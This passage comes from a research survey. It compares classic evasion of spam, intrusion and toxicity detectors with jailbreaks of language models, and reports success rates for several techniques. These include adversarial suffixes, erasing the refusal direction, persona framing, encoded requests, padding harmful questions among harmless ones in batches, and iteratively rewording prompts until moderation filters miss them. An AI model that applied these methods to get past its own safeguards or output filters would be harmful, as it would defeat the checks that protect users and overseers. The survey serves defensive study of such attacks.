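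Wagner and Soto chose a detector called pH because it was the only one whose full source code they could get. When a program makes unfamiliar sequences of system calls, pH raises an alarm and slows the program down, doubling the delay for each unfamiliar sequence among the last 128 calls. They trained pH for two days on a program that serves files over the internet, which handled hundreds of large downloads in that time. They then picked a published exploit for that program more or less at random and confirmed that pH detected it in its original form.

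Wagner and Soto's first search failed because three of the exploit's system calls did not appear in any normal behaviour that the disguised attack could reach, so adding filler could not hide them. They then changed the exploit's goal so that it no longer needed those calls, and after a few hours of work with the search program they had a version that raised no alarm.

The disguised attack is more than 130 system calls long, but only eight of those calls carry out the intrusion. As an independent check, Wagner and Soto ran the sequence through a related but stricter detector, which found nothing unfamiliar in it. pH can be set to tolerate a few unfamiliar sequences, but the attack did not rely on this tolerance, so a stricter setting would not have caught it.

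Wagner and Soto acknowledge the experiment's limits and conclude that it showed a risk existed but not how large it was. They did not build the disguised sequence into a working exploit or run it against a machine protected by pH. They tested one exploit, one vulnerable program, one configuration of one operating system, and one detector. They did not measure how much skill the attack would take or how closely an outsider could predict the database on a real target. They also did not estimate how many security holes give an intruder enough control to run such a long sequence.

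### Detectors that record more

Designers responded to mimicry by having detectors record more about each system call. Some checked which instruction in the program had made the call. Others also checked the call stack, the record of functions the program is in the middle of running. An intruder could still fake a single call, but control would then return to the legitimate program. Since most attacks need several calls, many researchers thought these checks made mimicry much harder.

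Kruegel, Kirda and colleagues (2005), in *Automating Mimicry Attacks Using Static Binary Analysis*, found a way for an intruder to regain control after handing it back to the program. Before handing it back, the intruder alters the program's memory so that the program later returns control to the intruder's code. The intruder can then make the next call and repeat the process. Finding a suitable alteration by hand can be very difficult, so they wrote a tool that analyses the program and looks for one automatically.

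The tool helped Kruegel and colleagues break into three small programs written for the test without triggering two of the improved detectors. They also ran it from 100 randomly chosen starting points in each of three real server programs, and it found a way to regain control from 83, 93 and 88 of them. Most of the failures occurred because the analysis reached the end of a function and could not determine where the program would go next, which a real attacker could often find out. They did not carry out complete attacks on the real programs, so these figures measure only whether an intruder could regain control, which is one step in an attack. Two years later, *Static Analysis on x86 Executables for Preventing Automatic Mimicry Attacks* (Bruschi, Cavallaro and Lanzi, 2007) presented a defence based on a map of the routes that execution can take through a program.

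Mimicry also works on detectors that monitor network traffic. The PAYL detector records how often each of the 256 byte values occurs in normal packets, the small units in which data travels over a network. An attack usually has a very different mix of bytes. In *Polymorphic Blending Attacks*, Fogla, Sharif and colleagues (2006) encoded an attack so that its most common bytes became ones common in normal traffic, then added padding bytes to match the normal mix more closely.

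They trained PAYL on 14 days of web traffic to their university department and gave the attacker access to traffic from one more day. Depending on packet size, the attacker needed only 8 to 14 packets to learn a usable profile of single bytes, and 18 to 40 for a version of PAYL that recorded pairs of neighbouring bytes. An existing tool that only added padding had got no attacks past a suitably tuned PAYL, but the blended attacks got through even at much stricter thresholds.

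The attacker needed more packets when the threshold was stricter. When PAYL flagged only 0.01% of normal packets, the blended attack could fit into one packet of the largest size tested. When PAYL flagged 10%, the same false positive rate as in Lowd and Meek's study, the attacker needed two or three of these packets to leave enough room for padding. With the smallest packets, the number rose from five to at least 12.

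Fogla and colleagues judged that recording pairs of bytes made the detector only marginally better. Disguised attacks got higher scores, but so did unusual normal packets, and the threshold had to rise to avoid too many false alarms. They thought that detectors which check whether a packet contains executable code might still catch the attack, because they examine what the data does and not just how often each byte occurs. These checks take more computing time, which makes them harder to run on a fast network.

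### Neural spam filters

Two decades after the good-word study, Hotoğlu, Sen and Can trained six neural filters on three public email collections and attacked them in several ways (*A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters*, 2025). Their main results come from a collection that combines email from employees of the energy company Enron with spam from other sources. Without an attack, each filter correctly classified between 97% and 99% of this mail.

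To decide which words to change, they asked one of the filters, a type of network known as an LSTM, to score each word by itself. They then deleted the words with the highest spam scores, replaced them with synonyms, or inserted random letters into them. In a separate test, the closest to a good-word attack, they added a sentence from legitimate mail to each spam message. The table gives the share of spam that each filter missed:

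| Filter | No attack | Legitimate sentence added | Synonyms | Letters inserted | Words deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 1% | 3% | 7% | 74% | 72% |
| LSTM with attention | 1% | 8% | 5% | 42% | 40% |
| Dense network | 1% | 18% | 6% | 43% | 42% |
| Convolutional network | 1% | – | 5% | 47% | 46% |
| Transformer | 3% | 5% | 5% | 28% | 28% |
| DistilBERT | 5% | 16% | 10% | 73% | 38% |

(The published figures for the convolutional network with an added sentence contradict one another.)

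The attacks that most reduced the filters' accuracy probably also did the most damage to the messages. Deleting the words most typical of spam may delete the sales pitch. Inserting letters at the rate used in these tests turned "localhost" into "loscahblhost", and a customer might not bother to decipher an advertisement written like that. Hotoğlu and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to verify whether an altered message is still spam. Adding a sentence leaves the original pitch intact, and substituting synonyms mostly preserves it, but neither attack got more than 18% of spam past any filter.

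These results are not enough to conclude that neural filters resist padding. One sentence is much less than the 100 words that Lowd and Meek allowed, and many of the words chosen for replacement had no synonym, so those messages changed little. The results do suggest that an attacker can practise on a substitute filter. The words were scored using only the LSTM, but changing them also made the other five filters miss far more spam. However, all six filters had learned from the same mail, and a spammer facing an unknown filter could not count on having a substitute trained on the same mail as the target.

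Hotoğlu and colleagues also had GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI language model, write 500 spam and 500 legitimate emails. Five of the six filters classified fewer than half of these correctly, which is worse than chance, while the sixth, DistilBERT, classified 71% correctly. The filters were trained on mail roughly two decades old, so part of the failure may be due to unfamiliar subjects and style rather than disguise.

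*Next-Generation Phishing* (2024) ran a more realistic test of filters in everyday use, with phishing emails that language models had rephrased without changing the message. On a set of 1,200 phishing and legitimate messages, rephrasing lowered the accuracy of Gmail's filter from 96.8% to as low as 88.0%, and that of SpamAssassin from 95.8% to 86.5%.

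## Experiments on moderation filters and language-model refusals

In the 2010s, websites began to use classifiers to find insults and hate speech in readers' comments. People who wanted to post abuse then had to get past a filter, as spammers did. *Context-Sensitive Malicious Spelling Error Correction* (2019) treats deliberate misspelling to evade spam filters and profanity detectors as a single problem. Moderation filters link the older work on spam with the newer work on chatbots.

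### Toxicity classifiers

Perspective, a service from Google and its sister company Jigsaw, scores how "toxic" a comment is. Its developers trained it on millions of comments that panels of ten people had rated. In *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments* (February 2017), Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues took nine abusive phrases from Perspective's demonstration website and altered the abusive words by putting a dot inside "stupid", doubling a letter in "idiot" or spacing out the letters of a word. The original phrases scored between 79% and 91%, and the altered ones between 2% and 20%.

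This was an active attack, with better feedback than Lowd and Meek's spammer had, because the website displayed the score and not just whether a message had passed. A misspelling that worked in one phrase usually worked in others, so an attacker could compile a reusable dictionary of misspellings, much like a list of good words.

Perspective also rated harmless phrases as toxic. When Hosseini and colleagues negated insults by inserting "not", as in saying that people were *not* stupid, the nine scores fell only to between 65% and 84%. The classifier seems to have responded mainly to certain words, which would explain why it flagged a denial and missed an insult with a dot inserted in it.

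Nine hand-picked phrases are enough to show that an attack is possible, but too few to measure how often it works. Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018), in *All You Need is "Love"*, rebuilt seven hate-speech classifiers from earlier papers and attacked each with six automatic text changes. Two altered words, two altered the spaces between words, and two added 10 to 50 harmless words at the end. The table gives F1 scores for the hateful posts. An F1 score combines the share of hateful posts that a classifier catches with the share of the posts it flags that are actually hateful, and ranges from 0 to 1.

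| Classifier and training data | No attack | Letters swapped | Common words added | Common words added, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character-based regression, Wikipedia | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| Character-based network, Wikipedia | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| Word-based network, Twitter set 1 | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.04 | 0.38 |
| Word-based network, Twitter set 2 | 0.76 | 0.27 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
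| Word-based network, Twitter set 3 | 0.69 | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.70 |
| Word-based LSTM, Twitter set 2 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| Word-based regression, three categories, Twitter set 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.44 |

Adding common words to a hateful comment is a good-word attack, and it worked on neural networks as well as on simple regressions. Gröndahl and colleagues attribute its success to classifiers that weigh the evidence for each category against the other, and so treat adding ordinary words to a hateful comment like adding hateful words to an ordinary one. Only the second addition changes whether the comment is hateful.

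The added words barely affected the last classifier in the table. It sorted posts into hateful, offensive and neither, and most of its training posts were offensive. Common English words rarely suggest an offensive post, so they did not push hateful posts into that category. To work, padding has to resemble posts in the category the classifier would otherwise choose, which may not be ordinary text. This was also the only classifier that retraining on padded posts made worse.

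Character-based classifiers were more robust than word-based ones when the attack changed word boundaries. Removing all the spaces turns a post into a single unknown word for a word-based classifier, and the F1 scores of all five word-based classifiers fell to 0.01 or below. The two character-based classifiers still scored 0.54 and 0.56.

Gröndahl and colleagues also repeated Hosseini's test. The nine misspelled phrases now scored between 38% and 94%, evidently because Google had updated Perspective. But when they removed the spaces and added the word "love", all nine scored below 40%, the threshold below which Perspective labelled a comment unlikely to be toxic.

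### Suffixes and the refusal direction

In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) searched for adversarial suffixes that made a model begin its reply by agreeing to the request, because a model that begins this way tends to go on to comply. A single suffix, found using 25 harmful requests, also worked on 98% of 100 new requests to Vicuna-7B and 84% of those to Llama-2-7B-Chat, two small models whose weights are public.

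The search needs access to a model's internals, which commercial developers keep private. Zou and colleagues therefore ran it on open models and tested the resulting suffixes on commercial ones, much as Wagner and Soto's intruder could practise on a private copy of the detector. Across 388 harmful requests, the best single short suffix succeeded about 47% of the time on GPT-3.5, 35% on GPT-4, 38% on Claude 1 and 36% on Google's PaLM 2, but only 2% on Claude 2. When an attacker could try several suffixes per request, the rates rose to 87% on GPT-3.5, 47% on GPT-4, 48% on Claude 1 and 66% on PaLM 2, but stayed at about 2% on Claude 2. The PaLM 2 figures are generous because any one of eight answers could count as a success. Without a suffix, no model complied with more than 8% of the requests.

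The attack transferred best to the GPT models, possibly because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's outputs. An attacker's substitute model may need something in common with the target, as with the neural spam filters that Hotoğlu and colleagues attacked.

To find out what such a suffix does inside a model, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, first looked for what drives refusal. They recorded the internal activations of 13 open chat models on harmful and on harmless requests, averaged each group and subtracted one average from the other. The result is a list of numbers called a direction, and it allows a simple measurement:

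refusal signal = sum over activations of activation × its weight in the refusal direction

Erasing this direction from a model's activations mostly stopped the model from refusing harmful requests. Adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. For example, one model declined to list the benefits of yoga because yoga might be dangerous. The direction is therefore a cause of refusal and not just a by-product of it.

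They then ran three versions of 128 harmful requests through Qwen 1.8B, a small open model. The refusal signal was strong for the plain requests and stayed strong when they added random text. An adversarial suffix of the same length reduced it to about the level seen with harmless requests.

The suffix resembles a good-word attack in that a weighted sum separates harmful from harmless inputs, the right added text moves an input to the harmless side, and random text does not. But the two attacks lower the sum in different ways. Good words offset the evidence against a sales pitch without reducing it. Arditi and colleagues examined the eight attention heads in Qwen that contributed most to the refusal signal. An attention head is a part of the network that selects which earlier words to draw information from. The suffix drew these heads' attention away from the request and towards itself, so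 they drew less information from the request and the evidence against it shrank.

Adding more text to a jailbreak prompt doesn't always help the attacker, whereas a naive Bayes spam score keeps falling as a spammer adds words common in legitimate email. Zou and colleagues found that a longer suffix raised the success rate on GPT-3.5 but lowered it on GPT-4, which often couldn't interpret the message and replied with a request for clarification.

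Arditi and colleagues analysed only one suffix on one model, and they acknowledge that their direction might represent "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal itself. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including safety refusals and replies that a task is beyond the model's abilities, and found that they correspond to different directions. But steering a model along any of these directions produced much the same trade-off between refusing more often and refusing requests it should answer.

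*Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, describes an experiment by Zhao and colleagues that separated a language model's signal for harmfulness from its signal for refusal. Some jailbreaks suppressed the refusal while the model still represented the request as harmful, so a probe might detect the harm even after the refusal has failed. In a linear spam filter, by contrast, nothing else marks a message as spam once its score is below the threshold.

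Suffix attacks seem to work less well on newer models. In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a later attack from this family and reported success on 97% of harmful requests to a GPT-4 Turbo model from 2023, but on none to a GPT-4o model from November 2024. The newer model may have been fixed against this specific kind of attack. Rando and colleagues point out that developers often respond to a published attack by adding filters or training against it, so the failure of an old attack is little evidence that a new one would fail.

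### Personas and claimed purposes

Persona framing needs no automated search. Developers penalise a model for refusing harmless instructions, so a prompt can include an instruction that looks harmless, such as "stay in character", but that the model can follow only by neglecting safety. *Jailbroken* (2023) calls this conflict between following instructions and staying safe "competing objectives", and applies the term to several other jailbreaks too.

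Arditi and colleagues mention a related hypothesis that such prompts change the character the model itself is playing, and therefore what that character would refuse. Neither account is settled. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls competing objectives a prominent hypothesis but says researchers still don't understand well enough why safeguards fail under particular jailbreaks.

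Fixed, human-written jailbreaks have worked much better on some models than on others. Arditi and colleagues compared attacks on 159 harmful requests. The human-written prompts succeeded less than 1% of the time on three Llama 2 models and 28% to 42% of the time on three Qwen models, where plain requests succeeded 7% to 10% of the time. Automatically generated suffixes tailored to each request succeeded 28% to 36% of the time on the same Llama models.

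This seems to conflict with Rando and colleagues, who say that manual attacks still outperform automated ones at finding a model's worst failures and list personas and social engineering among the successful methods. But a prompt written in advance is a passive attack, and a skilled person can attack actively by reading each reply and trying again. Lowd and Meek's spammers also did much better with feedback.

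Role-play alone seems to work poorly against newer models. An attack tested by Xin and colleagues, which wraps a request in layers of fiction, succeeded on 62% of requests to the older Vicuna model but only 5% or 6% of those to GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo. A method that also rewrites the request's wording succeeded on 76% and 90% of requests to those two models. The rewording may therefore matter more than the fiction, although the two methods differ in other ways.

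The closest classic counterpart is mimicry, but it fits some framings better than others. A user who falsely claims to be preparing a lesson can ask a chemistry question in exactly the words a real teacher might use. A safeguard that reads only the text, without knowing who sent it, has to answer both people or refuse both, just as a detector that sees only system calls has to treat identical sequences the same way.

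If competing objectives are the right explanation, a jailbreak that uses a fictional role works differently from a mimicry attack on an intrusion detector. The model has the full prompt and may even detect the harm, but its training to cooperate conflicts with its training to refuse. An intrusion detector has no competing objective that favors letting the intruder through. Recording more about each system call helps against mimicry, but a model that already has the relevant information would need training that changes its priorities.

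Separate safety classifiers are not built to please a user, so a role should affect them less. The measurements by Xin and colleagues fit this prediction. OpenAI's moderation service flagged 77% of plain harmful requests and 62% to 73% of the fictional versions. Llama Guard, an open classifier from Meta, flagged 96% of the plain requests and 87% to 90% of the fictional versions.

### Disguised wording

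*Jailbroken* uses the term "mismatched generalization" for the weakness that obfuscation exploits, which is that a model can read kinds of text its safety training did not cover. A misspelled spam word exploits a similar gap, because the customer recognises it but the filter treats it as an unknown word with no weight. Both disguises hide the evidence of harm, whereas good-word attacks leave it in place and add innocent words. With refusal training, however, the same network both reads the disguised request and decides whether to refuse it.

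Gröndahl and colleagues tested retraining and a spelling checker as defenses against deliberate misspelling. Retraining worked best when each word had only one disguised form. When they always replaced a given letter with the same number, one classifier's F1 score fell from 0.69 to 0.03, and retraining raised it to 0.76. When they swapped letters at random, retraining restored the same classifier's score to 0.61, while a spelling checker restored it to only 0.43. Chatbot users have far more disguises available, because they can explain a new code in the conversation and ask the model to apply it.

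CodeChameleon encodes a harmful request and presents it as part of a programming task. In *Safety in Batches?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this method on three commercial models from 2025 and 2026 with a public set of 100 harmful questions. CodeChameleon succeeded 22% of the time on GPT-5.3-Chat, 12% on Claude 4.6 Sonnet and 85% on Gemini 3 Flash. FlipAttack, which rearranges the text, succeeded 0%, 0% and 8% of the time on the same models. An old encoding can therefore keep working on one developer's model after others have largely dealt with it. All three models can presumably read the encoded task, so differences in safety training probably matter more here than differences in ability.

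Encoding also hides a request from small filters. Xin and colleagues found that OpenAI's moderation service flagged 77% of plain requests but only 1% to 10% of encoded ones, and Llama Guard flagged 96% of plain requests but only 35% to 56% of encoded ones. OpenAI's reasoning model o3, used as a filter, flagged at least 97%. These results are consistent with the argument by Ball and colleagues that a small classifier cannot decipher what a large model can.

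Encoding a harmful request can also make a filter more likely to flag it. InjecGuard, a small classifier that looks for manipulative prompts, caught fewer than half of the plain harmful requests but flagged every encoded one for six of the seven target models. Similarly, random dictionary words made advertisements look more like spam.

If the model replies to an encoded request in ordinary language, the defender has a second chance to detect the attack by checking the reply. With GPT-4o as the target, the moderation service flagged 10% of the encoded requests but 59% of the replies.

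### Harmless questions as padding

Companies sometimes put several unrelated questions into one prompt to save money, which is called batch prompting. Kim and colleagues placed one undisguised harmful question in a batch of harmless ones, such as school mathematics problems. The following table gives success rates on the set of 100 harmful questions. An attempt counted as a success if at least two of three safety classifiers labeled the answer harmful, so the rates do not measure how useful the answers were.

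| Model | Harmful question alone | Among harmless questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2% | 55% |
| Phi-4-14B | 0% | 65% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 2% | 82% |
| GPT-5.3-Chat | 0% | 52% |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0% | 66% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 53% |

A second set of 313 questions gave similar success rates, between 41% and 85%. Several older attacks that had almost stopped working on the commercial models did far worse in the same tests.

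Prompt length does not explain this. On Llama, batches succeeded 55% of the time with 906 tokens, while a method that surrounds the harmful question with long, related text succeeded 40% of the time with an average of 6,654 tokens. Another method, which supplies up to 128 examples of harmful questions with answers, never succeeded on that model.

Kim and colleagues suggest two causes. The first is how developers train models to prefer some responses over others, often with a reward model that scores each response for qualities such as helpfulness and safety. The researchers used four public reward models to score three possible responses to a batch of questions: refusing everything, refusing only the harmful question, or answering everything. As the number of harmless questions grew, both kinds of refusal lost some of their advantage over answering everything. In larger batches, answering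 everything even scored higher than refusing everything. Training a model on such scores would encourage refusal less, although the developers' own reward models are private and may behave differently.

The second cause appears inside the model. Measured along the refusal direction from Arditi and colleagues, the refusal signal weakened as the batch grew. Linear probes could still detect the harm at the harmful question, but the signal had faded by the end of the prompt, where the model begins its answer.

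Of all these jailbreaks, this one is closest to a good-word attack. The payload stays in plain language, and unrelated padding weakens a signal that should trigger a refusal. But the effect levels off after a few questions, while good words in a linear filter keep adding up. The order of the questions also matters, whereas a filter that adds up word weights would give the same score for every order. Moving the harmful question within a batch of seven changed the success rate on Llama from 5% to 48%.

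The parallel is even closer for safety classifiers that read the whole prompt. Llama Guard 4 detected 92% of the harmful questions when each stood alone, but only 27% when each was part of a batch of nine. The detection rate fell from 69% to 43% for OpenAI's moderation service and from 37% to 19% for Microsoft's. The padded prompts read like natural text, so a filter for unnatural text would not help much. These classifiers seem to share the false symmetry that Gröndahl and colleagues described, in which harmless material offsets harmful material. A classifier that scored each question separately should avoid this dilution if it could tell where each question began and ended.

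Retraining has worked very well in tests so far. Kim and colleagues trained Llama and Phi on 500 examples, each a batch of five questions. Training on good responses reduced the attack's average success rate on Llama from 41% to 24%. Direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favour a safe response over an unsafe alternative, reduced it to 0.5% on Llama and from 28% to 0.3% on Phi. The retrained models also resisted attacks that used larger batches and different harmful questions from those in training, and they answered harmless batches about as well as before.

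This looks much like the recovery of Lowd and Meek's filters after retraining on padded spam. It is more encouraging in one respect, because the improvement carried over to batches of a different size. But the researchers retrained only two small open models and did not test whether an attacker could defeat the new training by varying the padding. They reported the weakness to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

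### Jailbreaks against the whole pipeline

Most jailbreak studies attack a model without the filters that a company might place around it. Xin and colleagues tested ten published attacks on seven models together with six filters. They combined five existing benchmarks, removed near-duplicates and kept 417 harmful requests, each paired with a harmless request on the same topic. Five of the filters examined both prompts and replies, and the sixth examined only prompts.

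Nearly every attack was detectable by at least one filter. The table shows the filters' results at the input stage. The last four columns give the number of attempts out of 100 that both succeeded against the open model Mistral-7B and went undetected in the prompt, so lower is better for the defender.

| Filter | Plain harmful requests caught | Harmless requests blocked | Suffix attack missed | Automated rewording missed | Split request missed | Rewriting and nested story missed |
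|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation | 77% | 5% | 0 | 28 | 38 | 53 |
| Llama Guard | 96% | 6% | 0 | 12 | 15 | 10 |
| PromptGuard | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| InjecGuard | 47% | 6% | 0 | 71 | 33 | 17 |
| GradSafe | 97% | 12% | 28 | 11 | 37 | 82 |
| o3 | 99% | 14% | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

(Some of the published figures contradict one another, so small differences mean little.)

The suffix attack was the easiest to catch, although it succeeded on 99% of requests to Mistral when no filter was present. Attacks that disguise the meaning of a request less conspicuously tend to evade filters more often. Filters that use different measurements fail on different attacks. GradSafe, which measures how a model's parameters respond to a prompt, missed almost all the successful attacks that combined rewriting with a story, while Llama Guard missed 10 of them.

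PromptGuard's near-perfect record is worthless because it also flagged every harmless request. The general finding holds without PromptGuard because o3 also caught nearly everything. But o3 blocked 14% of the harmless requests, took more than 250 times as long as Llama Guard, and cost about one US cent per sample. "At least one filter" also refers to results from separate tests. A company that ran all six filters and blocked whatever any of them flagged would also get all their false positives.

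These false positive rates would probably be lower in ordinary traffic, because the harmless requests tested were chosen to resemble harmful ones. The requests wrongly flagged included one for a tutorial on the history of bomb technology and one for a poem about the Holocaust. Xin and colleagues blame words such as "bomb", which can trigger a filter even in a historical discussion. Perspective made the same kind of mistake with "not stupid" in 2017, though the newer filters do far more than look for particular words.

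In their overall pass rates, Xin and colleagues count an attempt as passed whenever no filter flags the prompt or the reply, even if the model refuses. A high pass rate therefore does not show that an attack produced anything harmful, although a low one is good evidence that the filters catch it. Their ten attacks also did not include the batches that Llama Guard 4 often missed.

Most of the attacks were also not designed to get past a filter. In a smaller experiment, Xin and colleagues compared two versions of a method that uses one language model to reword requests to another. They tested both against Mistral with OpenAI's moderation service in place. The standard version was designed only to make the model comply, and succeeded 28% of the time. The other kept trying until the answer also got past the filter, and succeeded 88% of the time, close to the 98% the method achieved with no filter.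 This second version needed an average of 3.4 rounds of rewording, up from 2.0.

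## Measurements of what survives the disguise

Lowd and Meek describe two ways to disguise a spam advertisement. Adding innocent words leaves the sales pitch intact, but misspelling the product's name makes it harder to read, though they did not measure how much harder. To evade the intrusion detector pH, Wagner and Soto had to change the goal of their attack. They judged the new goal about as harmful as the old one, but admitted that an attack needing no such change would have been more convincing.

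*A Plan for Spam* (Graham, 2002), which helped to popularise statistical filters, proposed using this kind of loss as a defence. Spammers can get around other barriers, but they always have to deliver a message, and a filter can learn to recognise it. At the time, at most 15 in a million recipients responded to spam, compared with 3,000 in a million for mailed catalogues, so spam was profitable only because sending it cost almost nothing. Graham reasoned that if filters let through nothing more enticing than a bland sentence with a link, even fewer people would respond and most businesses sending spam would give up.

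This prediction came partly true. According to a history of spamming excerpted in Scientific American's *Spam*, filters and new laws drove out people who merely wanted to sell something, because ordinary sales language and legal disclaimers had become liabilities. The criminals who remained replaced the payload instead of disguising it, switching to more deceptive kinds of message that got past the filters and still made readers act. Someone who wants a chatbot to answer a particular forbidden question has less room to change the payload, so a loss of quality might matter more.

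### Answers that comply but do not help

One early jailbreak study reported a 43% success rate against GPT-4 from translating requests into Scots Gaelic, and printed the beginning of an answer that appeared to explain how to make a bomb. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* and found that the full answers were mostly vacuous or incoherent.

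They then built a test called StrongREJECT, with 313 forbidden questions and a language model that grades the answers:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

"Refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and the other two ratings run from 0 to 1. An answer that agrees to help but offers nothing specific or convincing therefore scores the same as a refusal.

To check the grader, Souly and colleagues paid five people to rate 1,361 answers and compared the median human rating of each answer with the scores from several automated judges. The table shows how much each judge's scores differed from the human ratings on average, on a scale from 0 to 1.

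| Judge | What it checks | Average difference from people |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase matching | Whether the answer lacks a stock refusal phrase | +0.48 |
| Yes-or-no prompt | Whether the model refused | +0.35 |
| PICT | Whether the answer contains a given type of harmful content | +0.23 |
| GPT-4 Judge | How harmful the answer is | +0.21 |
| PAIR's judge | How far the answer breaks ethical, legal or safety rules | +0.15 |
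| OpenAI moderation | Whether the service flags the answer | −0.16 |
| HarmBench | Whether the answer shows a specified harmful behaviour | +0.01 |
| StrongREJECT | Refusal, specificity and persuasiveness | +0.01 |

The judges that checked only whether the model refused overstated jailbreak success the most. The exact amount of overstatement depends on the mix of answers, and few of the jailbreaks in this sample worked well against the guarded models.

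Two further experiments tested whether the jailbreaks made the answers worse. In one, Souly and colleagues applied 37 jailbreaks to forbidden questions and gave the resulting prompts to Dolphin, a model without safety training. Dolphin would have answered the questions without a jailbreak, so any drop in its score had to come from a loss of ability. In the other, they applied the same jailbreaks to 171 harmless exam questions for GPT-4o. In both experiments, the jailbreaks that were best at overcoming refusals in safety-trained models tended to damage the answers most.

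An attacker can, however, try more than one jailbreak. Against GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.1 70B, no single method had an average score above 0.74, but using whichever of the 37 methods the grader scored highest on each question raised the average to between 0.95 and 0.99. A person who didn't know the subject might pick the wrong answer, especially since StrongREJECT gives convincing answers higher scores without checking that they are correct.

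### How the judge changes the success rate

Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six judges on two sets of answers that people had already labelled. Five of the judges rely on a general-purpose language model, and Mu used the same model for all five so that differences would come from the method of judging. On the first set of 400 answers, JADES matched the human labels 92.3% of the time, StrongREJECT 89.5% and HarmBench 88.3%.

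The second set was harder because it contained no refusals. People had labelled 73 of its 330 answers (22%) as successful jailbreaks. The judge from JailbreakBench, which gives one overall verdict, matched these labels on 85.5% of the answers. Its other scores imply that it counted about 85 successes (26%), of which about 30 were really failures, and missed about 18 others. Its success rate was therefore fairly close to the human figure, even though more than a third of the successes it counted were wrong. If such errors are more common with some attacks than with others, a ranking of attacks could be badly wrong. JADES would have counted about 77 successes, with about 10 of them wrong.

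JADES splits the harmful question into weighted parts and scores the answer to each. StrongREJECT also breaks the judgment into parts, and Mu suggests that both did well for this reason. The first set of answers came from the team that developed JADES, which may have given JADES an advantage on that set, but it also came first on the other.

These results cast some doubt on older success rates. Mu cites the suffix study by Zou and colleagues as an example of judging by refusal phrases, the method that overstated success most in the StrongREJECT comparison. Newer definitions can also be lenient; Mu counted partly successful answers as successes. When Cunningham and colleagues tested their classifiers, they counted an answer as harmful if it met at least half as many of a rubric's criteria as an unguarded model's answer. A jailbreak could therefore lose almost half the detail and still count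 as a success.

### The jailbreak tax

Judging whether bomb instructions would work takes expertise, and to measure a loss, a researcher also needs to know how well the model would have answered without the jailbreak. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, got around both problems by using harmless questions with known answers. They made models refuse mathematics or biology, used jailbreaks to get answers anyway, and checked whether the answers were right. They defined the loss as follows:

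jailbreak tax = (accuracy of the unguarded model − accuracy of the jailbroken answers) / accuracy of the unguarded model

Refusals do not count towards the accuracy of the jailbroken answers, so a jailbreak that rarely works can still have a low tax.

The tax, or loss of accuracy, varied widely among the eight types of attack. Without safeguards, Llama 3.1 70B solved 93.9% of a set of grade-school mathematics problems. The PAIR attack, in which a second language model keeps rewording the prompt until Llama complies, reduced its accuracy by 91%, to roughly 8%. Filling the prompt with examples of a model answering forbidden questions reduced accuracy only slightly. An instruction that simply countermanded the safeguard restored full accuracy, so the safeguard itself did not cause the loss.

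For a more realistic test, Nikolić and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Haiku's existing safety training. They rewrote mathematics problems to involve subjects such as bombs, which made the model refuse most of them. As a control, they also rewrote the problems to involve unicorns and magic potions, and kept only those the model could solve in this form. PAIR and a related method got answers to over 99% of the bomb problems, but accuracy fell by up to 26%.

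Nikolić and colleagues found no clear link between how often a jailbreak worked and how much it reduced accuracy, whereas Souly and colleagues had found that more successful jailbreaks reduced model performance more. Their results also differ on PAIR, which was among the most effective attacks in Souly and colleagues' StrongREJECT tests but reduced accuracy the most in Nikolić and colleagues' mathematics tests. The difference may come from the scoring. A mathematics problem has one right answer, which a slip in reasoning will miss, while a detailed and convincing response can score highly on StrongREJECT even if it is wrong.

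Cunningham and colleagues measured how much two jailbreaks lower accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. Both jailbreaks scatter a request across a longer text and disguise the answer. Claude Opus 4 got 74.2% right without a disguise, 32.3% with one jailbreak and 49% with the other. By the formula above, these are taxes of 56% and 34%. The formula doesn't account for guessing, though. Each question has four options, so random guessing would get 25% right, and the first jailbreak left Claude Opus 4 only about seven points above that.

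Cunningham and colleagues did not find these losses reassuring. Two similar jailbreaks caused very different losses, which suggested to them that attackers could probably find others that got past the safeguards with smaller ones.

### Losses in more capable models

Nikolić and colleagues also compared three sizes of Llama 3.1, and the largest lost about as much accuracy as the smaller ones. Newer evidence suggests that more capable models lose less. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tested 28 jailbreaks on five sets of harmless biology and science questions. The average loss was 33.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, and 7.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 when it reasoned longest. The table gives accuracy without a jailbreak, followed by the average across the jailbreaks.

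| Model | Hard science questions | Biosecurity knowledge | Cloning problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 65% → 39% | 82% → 55% | 58% → 40% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74% → 57% | 86% → 78% | 67% → 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83% → 69% | 89% → 82% | 76% → 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, longest reasoning | 92% → 87% | 90% → 88% | 97% → 73% |

The cloning problems, which concern laboratory procedures for copying DNA, are an exception to the trend. Accuracy rose faster without a jailbreak than with one, so the loss from jailbreaking grew from 17% for Opus 4.5 to 25% for Opus 4.6.

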